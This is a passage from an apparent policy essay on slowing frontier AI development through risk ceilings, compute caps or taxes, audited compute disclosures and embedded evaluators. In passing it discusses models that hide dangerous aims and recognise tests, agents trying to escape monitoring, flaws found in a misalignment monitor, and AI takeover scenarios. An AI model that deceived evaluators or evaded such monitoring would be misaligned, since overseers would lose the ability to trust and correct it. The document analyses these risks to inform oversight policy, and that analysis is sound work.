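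In August the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with other governments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also signed a White House accord on safety practices, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary too. The United States has testing before release, and officials have used it to hold a model back, but outsiders cannot see what a model must do to pass.

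Amodei wants mandatory testing by the government or licensed third parties. But a fixed test period would do little to slow progress, because delaying every model by 30 days would leave the intervals between models unchanged. Testing would widen the intervals only if the test period kept getting longer or some models failed.

### Slowing the spread without slowing the research

Limits on deployment slow the spread of a capability through society. Mythos Preview's partners had about two months to fix software before the public got a model of the same class. Schools, employers and police forces would also benefit from more time to adapt. However, the limits also delay the benefits for everyone without early access, including other defenders.

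Limits on release have much less effect on development because the developer's own staff keep using the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that did noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. Staff used both heavily for coding, long-running tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. When Mythos Preview appeared, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* had suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for themselves.

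A long hold widens the gap between private and public models. If research continued at 1.4 ECI points a month while the public models stayed the same, a three-month hold would increase the lead that Brinton found for Anthropic's internal models from 5 points to about 9. Legislators and outside researchers would then be judging AI by models well behind the ones that matter most.

Holding back a release also does not prevent accidents inside the company. According to Fortune, a model that OpenAI had never released played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

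Restrictions on the first stage, internal use, can slow research. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and it now requires such models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. OpenAI also stopped training new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. These measures are more like a waiting period than a limit on customers.

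A release hold could still slow research indirectly, because sales pay for chips. If lost revenue left a company with 10% less R&D compute than it would otherwise have had, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithmic progress would be about 5% slower, assuming labour was unaffected. Rivals might slow down more, since they could not distil the unreleased model.

In the short term, a hold on release could speed up research, because chips that would have served the new model to customers could be used for research instead. In Larsen and Dean's example company, moving a quarter of the chips used for customers to research would speed up algorithmic progress by about 3%. But a company with more demand than it can meet would probably use the freed chips to sell more access to its older models, so a short hold would change the speed of research very little.

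Money from investors may also make up for lost sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's November essay. The essay covered many other plans, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the release hold itself, but it gives no sign that they expected a serious loss. A year-long hold while rivals sold better models would be much more likely to cut into the research budget.

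## Tying the speed limit to measured risk

A regulator that can cap research compute, impose waiting periods or hold back releases still has to decide how strict to be. It could tie the limits to measured risk, so that development slows when risk rises and speeds up when safeguards improve.

Tying the speed limit to measured risk creates a feedback loop with four parts. The first is a gauge, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or an estimated chance of catastrophe. The second is a target, the value the regulator wants the gauge to show. The third is a rule that tightens or loosens the limit based on the gap between the two. The fourth is a delay, because it takes time to run tests, for officials to decide, and for companies to adjust.

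### Rules for tightening and loosening

A threshold rule switches between two settings. Fist and Khan suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that CAISI define unacceptable levels of risk from automated AI research. If a company exceeded one of these levels, the government would consider moving researchers and compute from that research to safety, public resilience and wider use of existing AI.

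Under a proportional rule, the cut grows with the amount by which risk exceeds the target. A third type of rule tightens quickly and loosens slowly. The table applies all three to invented readings, with a target of 1% risk a month and 100 units of research compute. The threshold rule halves compute whenever risk is above the target. The proportional rule removes 10 units for every tenth of a percentage point above it. The third rule makes the same cuts as the proportional rule but restores at most five units a quarter.

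| Quarter | Measured monthly risk | Threshold | Proportional | Quick to tighten, slow to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 50 | 90 | 85 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The threshold rule is the easiest to write into law, but companies would fight over tiny differences in the reading, since a company would lose half its research at 1.01% and none at 0.99%. The proportional rule mostly avoids this, but it can leave risk above the target. If risk stays at 1.2% with 80 units, the rule makes no further cut. The regulator could keep cutting every quarter until risk fell, but if each cut took six months to show up in the gauge, the regulator would cut at least once more before seeing the first cut's effect.

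Loosening the limit slowly makes sense if going too slowly loses a few months and going too fast could do permanent harm. It also prevents a sudden jump in speed when the danger passes. The drawback is that a falsely high risk reading slows the company for longer. One false reading of 1.2% each year would hold the company to an average of 87.5 units, even if the true risk never exceeded the target.

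*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for limits that change with the evidence. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and scaling is irreversible. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears less of the harm than society does or gains more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, revised as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed outcome. The cap keeps the company from going too fast. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it does so because it sees value in waiting for more information, and society, which has more to lose, benefits from that caution. The model has only one company, so it leaves out competition.

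### How early the limit must trigger

Suppose that capability rises by v points a month, and that measuring, deciding and acting take d months. Capability rises by v × d between the moment it reaches the trigger and the moment the limit takes effect. For the limit to take effect in time, the trigger must therefore satisfy:

trigger ≤ dangerous level − v × d

At the ECI's older rate of 16.6 points a year, a six-month delay requires a margin of 8.3 points. If progress is twice as fast, the margin doubles to 16.6 points. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows which score is dangerous or whether the ECI measures the abilities that matter.

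| Delay | Margin at 16.6 points a year | Margin at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 12 months | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| 24 months | 33.2 | 66.4 |

The longer delays are realistic if the government has to write the rule after the alarm. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that ordinary US rule-making takes 12 to 24 months and is followed by lawsuits that could freeze the rule. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 and cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. If 210 were the dangerous level, a 24-month delay at double speed would require a trigger at about 144, which Astra has already passed. With a six-month delay, the trigger would be about 193.

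ptd's own trigger of 205 would leave only five points, or less than two months at double speed. ptd chose it with a rough calculation that treats every five ECI points as a doubling of danger. By ptd's account, the worst AI-enabled attack so far did $3–6 billion of damage, and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster did about $700 billion. The difference is about seven or eight doublings, which puts damage on Chernobyl's scale at a score of roughly 203 to 208. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and presents the proposal as a politically feasible first step.

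The basic margin is also too small if progress accelerates during the delay. If speed doubled steadily over six months, capability would rise by about 12.5 points instead of 8.3. A limit that only slows development needs a still larger margin, because capability keeps rising after the limit takes effect. If society needed another year to prepare and the limit halved the original speed, the regulator would have to add another 8.3 points to the margin. The limit may also slow development less than expected. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

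Deciding in advance shortens the delay. Calero suggests automatic circuit-breakers that trip when a measurement crosses a threshold, or a schedule on which the limits tighten or loosen unless someone overrides it. Both avoid a long debate when delay would do the most harm, but an automatic rule would also act on false readings.

### The AI Futures Project's risk budget

The AI Futures Project would ideally tie the speed limit directly to risk. The government would require each frontier company to give several outside assessors employee-level access. Each assessor would forecast the existential risk the company poses over a coming period, including the chance that AI irreversibly takes power from humanity. The government would take a weighted average of the forecasts, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a ceiling such as 1% a month. The assessors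 have to forecast the risk because a single failure could be irreversible.

Besides slowing down, a company above the risk ceiling could withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving, pay for better monitoring, or use algorithms that are safer but need ten times as much compute. A cap on research compute rewards none of these. A risk ceiling would also slow companies most when the danger was greatest, whereas limiting research to a constant share of compute would not.

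The 1% figure comes from the worked example behind Gan's scenario of an 18-month transition at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project supposes that a risk ceiling could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at 1% a month each, and independent risks, the total chance of catastrophe after n months is:

1 − 0.99^(3n)

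This reaches 40% in about 17 months, so the group's arithmetic works for a transition about that long. But the ceiling is meant to slow the transition. If the transition took 30 months, the total would reach 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% per company. These totals also assume that the companies' risks are independent. If the companies used such similar methods that all three would fail together or not at all, the total after 17 months would be only 16%.

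The group calls its ceiling "enormously high" compared with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the group thinks getting down to 1% might be extremely difficult while AI is improving so rapidly.

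### What a risk ceiling would require

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this example with a somewhat higher ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company. At full speed, the three companies' combined risk stays below the ceiling for the first 13 months. It then rises about 24-fold in five months, doubling roughly every month. Quarterly assessments would be too slow for such a rise, and a six-month delay would miss it entirely.

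Slowing down doesn't reduce every kind of risk. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. State hazard builds up every month. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. If a company takes twice as long over the same advance, its monthly step hazard halves, but its total step hazard stays the same and it adds months of state hazard. It could therefore meet a monthly ceiling without making the whole transition safer. The extra time lowers total risk only if people use it to improve safety.

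Even a complete halt to training would not be enough if the models already in use exceeded the ceiling. The company would have to withdraw them or protect against them better. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety knowledge. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to reach the ceiling, which would take about 17 months with every chip devoted to safety.

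Gan allows 30 months for the whole transition, which is the 18 months it takes at full speed plus a year's delay before a rival could catch up. If safety research is only about half as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and this deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%, so the scenario can test whether the group's assumptions are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true.

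A government could commit to a limit on risk and accept whatever delay that requires, or commit to a limit on delay and accept the risk that remains. To commit to both, it would need better evidence about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Assessors inside a company could see how it uses its compute, how easily outsiders could steal its models, and whether its agents had tried to escape monitoring. They could also check whether it had trained a model to appear safer than it was, ask who has the authority to shut a model down, and rehearse doing so. None of this gives them a probability, and a METR risk report that the AI Futures Project cites as an existing outside assessment contains no numerical risk estimates.

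The assessors would also have to agree on what they were forecasting. The AI Futures Project notes that a late sign of takeover, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

Assessors would learn very slowly from experience whether their forecasts of catastrophe were accurate. If three companies each imposed a 1% monthly risk, the chance of a year without catastrophe would be about 70%. If each imposed a 3% risk, it would be about 33%. A year without catastrophe is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, which makes it weak evidence that the lower figure is right. Assessors could build a track record by forecasting smaller incidents, but someone who predicts security breaches well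 may still be wrong about AI takeover.

Expert estimates of AI risk differ widely. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75% with a forecasting group's 25% for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and with surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. Part of the difference arises because these figures cover different periods and events, but people also disagree when they answer the same questions. In 2022, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute found large differences between specialists and generalist forecasters about AI risk, and the institute ran a follow-up project in 2023 to find out why.

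Suppose three assessors put the risk of a full-speed, 18-month transition at 75%, 25% and 5%. Divided equally among three companies, these estimates become about 2.5%, 0.53% and 0.1% per company each month. The companies would have to slow down if the average were used, because at 1.05% it is just above the ceiling, but not if the median were used, because at 0.53% it is well below.

Broader surveys give little help in deciding whether a particular company's risk is above or below 1% a month. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. With practical precautions, they still put it above 5% for all 24. These estimates support taking precautions, but "catastrophic" included losses of over $100 billion,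 which are far less severe than the end of human control.

Assessors might agree more about how much the risk has changed than about how high it is. One who put the risk at 0.1% and another who put it at 2.5% could both conclude that it had doubled since the last quarter. A rule could tighten the limit when most assessors saw a large increase. Someone would still have to choose the starting limit, and the rule would not slow a company whose risk was already far too high but steady.

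### What a safety case can show

In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim, such as "using this model in our research will not lead to a catastrophe", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. As models become more capable, the first argument fails and the developer has to rely on the other two.

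Suppose assessors see a 20% chance that a model is hiding dangerous aims and want to bring it below 1%. They need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear with a safe model as with a deceptive one. If a safe model always passes a test and a deceptive one passes half the time, a pass is only twice as likely from the safe model. Passing five independent tests of this kind would be enough. But the tests may not be independent, because a deceptive model that recognises one may recognise them all. The other four would then add almost nothing.

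Recent work on quantifying AI risk suggests that missing scenarios are as serious a problem as missing data. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential catastrophes have never happened and that analysts have never thought of them. A risk total that leaves them out will be too low. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while a separate group estimates their likelihood and damage, much as insurance underwriters do. It acknowledges that this cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews the whole risk management process, from planning to mitigation, and lists the lack of scientific or technical consensus as a separate category of unsolved problem.

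Regulators can demand more of developers in other industries than in AI. CFG, a European think tank, found that in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and developers have to show that their products stay within that limit. Those developers can usually test for conditions the agency defined beforehand, but a frontier model may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

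People who support pacing disagree about whether to rely on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project called risk ceilings its best guess at the ideal system, then nearly four months later published Westover's case against relying on safety cases for now on its blog. elifland and romeo report that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, would rather block the internal use of risky models than move compute away from research, and that he favors this mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. If the assessments work, Hubinger's approach targets the danger more precisely, but a direct limit on research doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

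### A cap or a price

The regulator could also respond to rising risk by raising a price, such as a tax on research compute. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the standard comparison between regulating by price and regulating by quantity in 1974. As Gan puts it, each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A cap fixes how much compute companies use for research but leaves the cost to them uncertain, while a tax fixes the extra cost of each chip-hour but leaves the amount of research uncertain.

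Suppose that each further unit of compute is worth b less to companies than the one before, and does h more harm. The regulator misjudges what compute is worth to them by a random amount with variance σ². In a simple version of Weitzman's model, the best tax then beats the best cap by an average of:

σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

If b is 1, the tax is better by σ²/4 when h is 0.5, and the cap is better by σ² when h is 3. Under a tax, companies buy more compute when it turns out to be more valuable than expected. This is good if the extra research does little additional harm, but very bad if it takes them over a dangerous threshold. Calero therefore pairs a cap for sudden dangers with a tax for gradual ones.

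This argument for a cap is weaker when we don't know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 300 units, each extra unit in that range adds the same half a percentage point to the chance of crossing it. Expected harm then rises at a constant rate, so h is zero and a tax is better according to the formula.

The argument for a cap is stronger for AI, because compute may become more valuable and more dangerous for the same reason. If AI systems suddenly become much better researchers, companies will want far more compute to run them. Under a fixed tax, research would expand just when the regulator wanted it to slow down. The regulator could raise the tax, but it would have to guess how companies would respond, and the delay would use up part of its margin.

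Taxes have practical problems too. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that a company which halves the compute needed for an answer also halves the tax on it. Research taxes would also shrink. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, the tax on reaching a given capability falls by about 71% a year unless the rate rises. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres encourage companies to move computing to other states or countries. Gan's companion paper on compute allocation cites research showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A developer that saw little danger might well buy the most compute.

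A cap can do great damage if the regulator sets it too low, and it doesn't direct compute to the most valuable projects. Tradable permits would help with the second problem, as they do for carbon emissions. But Calero notes that a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, while a computing operation used in frontier research is more dangerous than one at a small start-up.

Calero would tax companies just below the cap, but the best rule in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model lets a company go right up to the limit without a penalty, because a tax could make it stop too early. Their model doesn't count any benefit from the tax revenue, which Calero would use to help society adapt. A cap seems better for preventing a catastrophe, and a tax is easier to justify if the government has a good use for the money.

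### Pressure on assessors and political abuse

Companies would gain a great deal from lower risk estimates. In the example with three assessors, replacing the most pessimistic one with someone who agreed with the middle estimate would reduce the average from 1.05% to 0.39%, and the companies could continue at full speed. Using the median would protect against one captured assessor, but it would also ignore an assessor who alone noticed a real danger.

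The AI Futures Project thinks it would be hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It warns that a badly run system could displace limits that are harder to game. Companies would also have reason to focus on keeping next month's estimate low rather than on alignment research that might take years to produce results.

A government could abuse the system to punish a company by favouring assessors who considered it dangerous. The company would struggle to prove bias, because the assessors would be judging the risk of an event that had never happened. The government might also go easy on a company it liked. Corruption is possible under a compute cap too, but investigators can compare the company's records with the legal limit. Fist and Khan recommend avoiding any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

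Publishing each assessor's estimate and reasoning would make bias easier to spot, although companies would want to keep some of the evidence secret. Paying assessors from a common fund and appointing them for fixed terms would make them less dependent on any one company or administration.

Legislators could also limit how far the risk estimates can move the cap on research compute. They could set a range, say 10% to 30% of a company's total compute, and let the assessors' findings determine where in that range to set a single cap for the whole industry. A captured panel then couldn't remove the limit, and a hostile government couldn't use the panel to single out one company. But a common cap would weaken the main advantage of a risk budget, because a company that made its own models safer would get no higher a cap than its careless rivals.

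## Checking that a company has slowed down

A company can gain a lot by quietly exceeding a limit, so outsiders need a way to check that it complies. They cannot rely on what developers publish now. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them.

### What an outsider has to confirm

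| Limit | What an outsider has to confirm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval between releases | Release dates | Deciding which releases count |
| Waiting period before internal use | When training ended and which models researchers used afterwards | Internal use leaves no public trace |
| Cap on training runs | Operations in each run | Finding runs that nobody reported |
| Cap on the research share | Total compute and the purpose of each job | Many jobs have several purposes |
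| Perplexity ceiling | The base model's score on a secret text | Developers can raise the score on purpose |
| Safety condition or risk ceiling | How dangerous a model is with its safeguards | Experts disagree about the tests |

Dates are the easiest thing to check. If a company files a digital fingerprint of a model on 1 March, it cannot later substitute another model or claim that it filed in January.

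Compute is harder to check because the total is summed over a huge number of jobs, but chips cost money and use electricity, so an auditor can compare a company's figures with invoices and power meters. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site that draws 70 megawatts cannot be running many more than 50,000 of them.

A job's purpose leaves no such physical evidence. Two jobs can run for the same time on the same chips with nearly the same code, while one trains a model to admit mistakes and the other trains it to write better software. An auditor has to read the code and data and use judgement to tell them apart.

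Some limits require both easy and hard checks. Under a waiting period, an auditor can easily confirm the filing date but needs records of the company's chips to confirm nobody used the model too early. Larsen and Dean argue that almost every pacing rule has this problem, because a company could ignore the rule on some of its compute and hide it.

### Verified compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish regular accounts of how they use their compute, and that an independent auditor check them. The scheme has six steps.

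First, the company logs every job. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also links to its code and data, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it. For a customer's request, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the conversation. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. In that case, the auditor can see how much compute the request took but not what it was for.

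Second, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the H100. If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on it plus 1,500 hours on H100s make 4,000 H100-hours. The ratio depends partly on judgement, because one chip may be much better than another at training but only slightly better at running models for customers.

Third, AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs are capabilities work, using Larsen and Dean's broad definition.

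Fourth, the company estimates how much compute is idle. This includes spare chips, out-of-service chips and new racks not yet in use. An auditor has to check this figure carefully, because a chip running an unlogged job looks idle in the database.

Fifth, the company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks. It reports the share of compute for each use, the method, the chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

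If a company had mislabelled 10% of that compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be only 45%, although repeated samples would raise it. Sampling helps only if the descriptions are accurate.

In the sixth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure.

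### What a 6% error would mean

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% of it for capabilities R&D could be using 21%, or 40% more than a 15% cap allows. By Greenblatt's formula, its algorithmic progress would be about 16% faster than at 15%, if labour were unaffected. If the company used 64% before the cap, its progress would still slow to about 61% of its former speed, instead of the intended 52%.

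A regulator could allow for the error by setting the reported limit at 9%, so that the true figure would not exceed 15%. But an honest company would then have to slow to about 41% of its former speed.

The same error matters more under a stricter cap. With the AI Futures Project's 5% cap, the error would let a company use 11%, more than twice the cap. If the cap fell to about 2% to keep research compute constant as the company grew, the same error would let it use about four times the cap. Auditing would therefore have to become more accurate as the cap fell.

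The main weaknesses of these checks are that they can miss compute held elsewhere, such as by another company, and capabilities work labelled as something else. Larsen and Dean worry that staff could gradually find arrangements like these that make the figures look better, without anyone telling an explicit lie. They recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not holding compute elsewhere or mislabelling capabilities work. Executives could still deceive the auditor, and a group of employees could deceive the executives.

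No outsider has yet tested the scheme at full scale, and Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have examined how the company divides its compute.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who sees only a company's database can miss what its staff know. In the September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to admitting them immediately, whatever other companies did.

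Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release and the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Inside access has already proved useful during shorter visits. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities.

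Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after Amodei's essay. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion each in evaluation over five years, and that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture but thought pooled or government funding would be better.

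In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, whose staff had been working there since August. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

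METR had read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so in its November reports it could publicly question the company's account of its warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". But Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

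Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | Staff or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, including faster AI research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models undermine human control |
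| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training |

None of the announced OpenAI assessments focuses on how the company divides its compute or how fast its research is going. They may reveal a dangerous model, but they would not show whether OpenAI had slowed down.

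In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. They can ask for more access and will report any requests that OpenAI refuses. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment. It expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

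Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish something learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

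OpenAI restricts assessors' conversations with its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

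Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. The pilots plausibly meet the weaker White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon took part in earlier pilot risk assessments with METR, but Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only frontier developers that have announced embedded programmes.

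### How independent the evaluators are

Current checks on AI companies are weaker than bank supervision. Government examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can order the bank to change what it does. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

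METR contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold after that criticism came out, so its ties have not stopped it from publishing an awkward finding. They may still affect what it publishes. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced which redactions it challenged. It had also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

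METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for access. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators could remove much of that dependence. Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in November, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for the evaluators, much as some bank regulators charge fees to the banks they supervise.

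Evaluators also become targets for spies as they learn more secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information.

### Whistleblowers and false statements

An engineer may notice a mislabelled project that an auditor would miss. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

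SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report lawbreaking. SB 53 protects reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who wanted to talk to an outside evaluator would need the company's permission or a stronger law.

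If a company slows down voluntarily and never puts the promise in writing, an employee who sees it speed up again may also have nothing illegal to disclose. Larsen and Dean therefore want compute disclosures to become part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires companies to publish. The law forbids materially false statements about following that framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

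The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. Even if a court treated every false fortnightly disclosure as a separate violation, the maximum fines for a year would total only $26 million.

Larsen and Dean propose moving the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as a company's financial reports. Investors can sue a listed company over false statements that matter to them, and executives who knowingly certify a false report risk prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, which could make reporting worthwhile for an employee who would lose a well-paid job. Larsen and Dean expect such penalties to make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully themselves.

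Stricter liability could also make companies disclose less or describe their work more vaguely. A rule would have to specify which figures companies must publish and how to calculate them, because it would be hard to hold a company liable for misclassifying research without defined categories.

### Checking between countries

Most of these methods rely on courts that can punish a company for lying. A foreign government could order its companies to falsify their logs and jail anyone who told an inspector. Rival countries would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the other side's honesty.

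*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as the size of a training run or the split between training and running models, would not be enough. If so, even a much-improved version of Larsen and Dean's disclosures could not verify a slowdown between the United States and China.

A chip registry would be the simplest addition. Manufacturers would report each advanced chip they made, and owners would report where it was and any later sale. Governments could start registering new chips fairly soon, because few companies make them. Finding the chips that already exist would be harder. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute is so uncertain that a declaration could leave out the equivalent of a million H100s and still look plausible. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, in about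 a month. Smuggling makes the missing chips harder to find, because many of them would have no accurate sales record.

Inspectors could visit data centres to compare the chips with the registry. Large sites are hard to hide because of their buildings, power lines and cooling, though smaller sites would be easier to miss. People already know how to count and seal equipment, but no agreement gives international inspectors access to AI data centres. Inspectors would also learn little from a visit about what the chips were doing the week before.

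Reporting built into the hardware could show what happens between visits. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running. These statements help a customer who does not trust a cloud company, but they are much less useful between rival states. China would have to trust an American manufacturer's security, and the United States would have to assume that Chinese engineers could open the chip and tamper with it.

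*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a method that doesn't require inspectors to trust the other side's chips. All data entering or leaving a group of computers would pass through equipment that the inspectors control and that records fingerprints of the encrypted traffic. Inspectors would pick outputs at random and ask the operator to show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, would have produced them. The better that computation predicts an output, the less information from forbidden work could be hidden in it.

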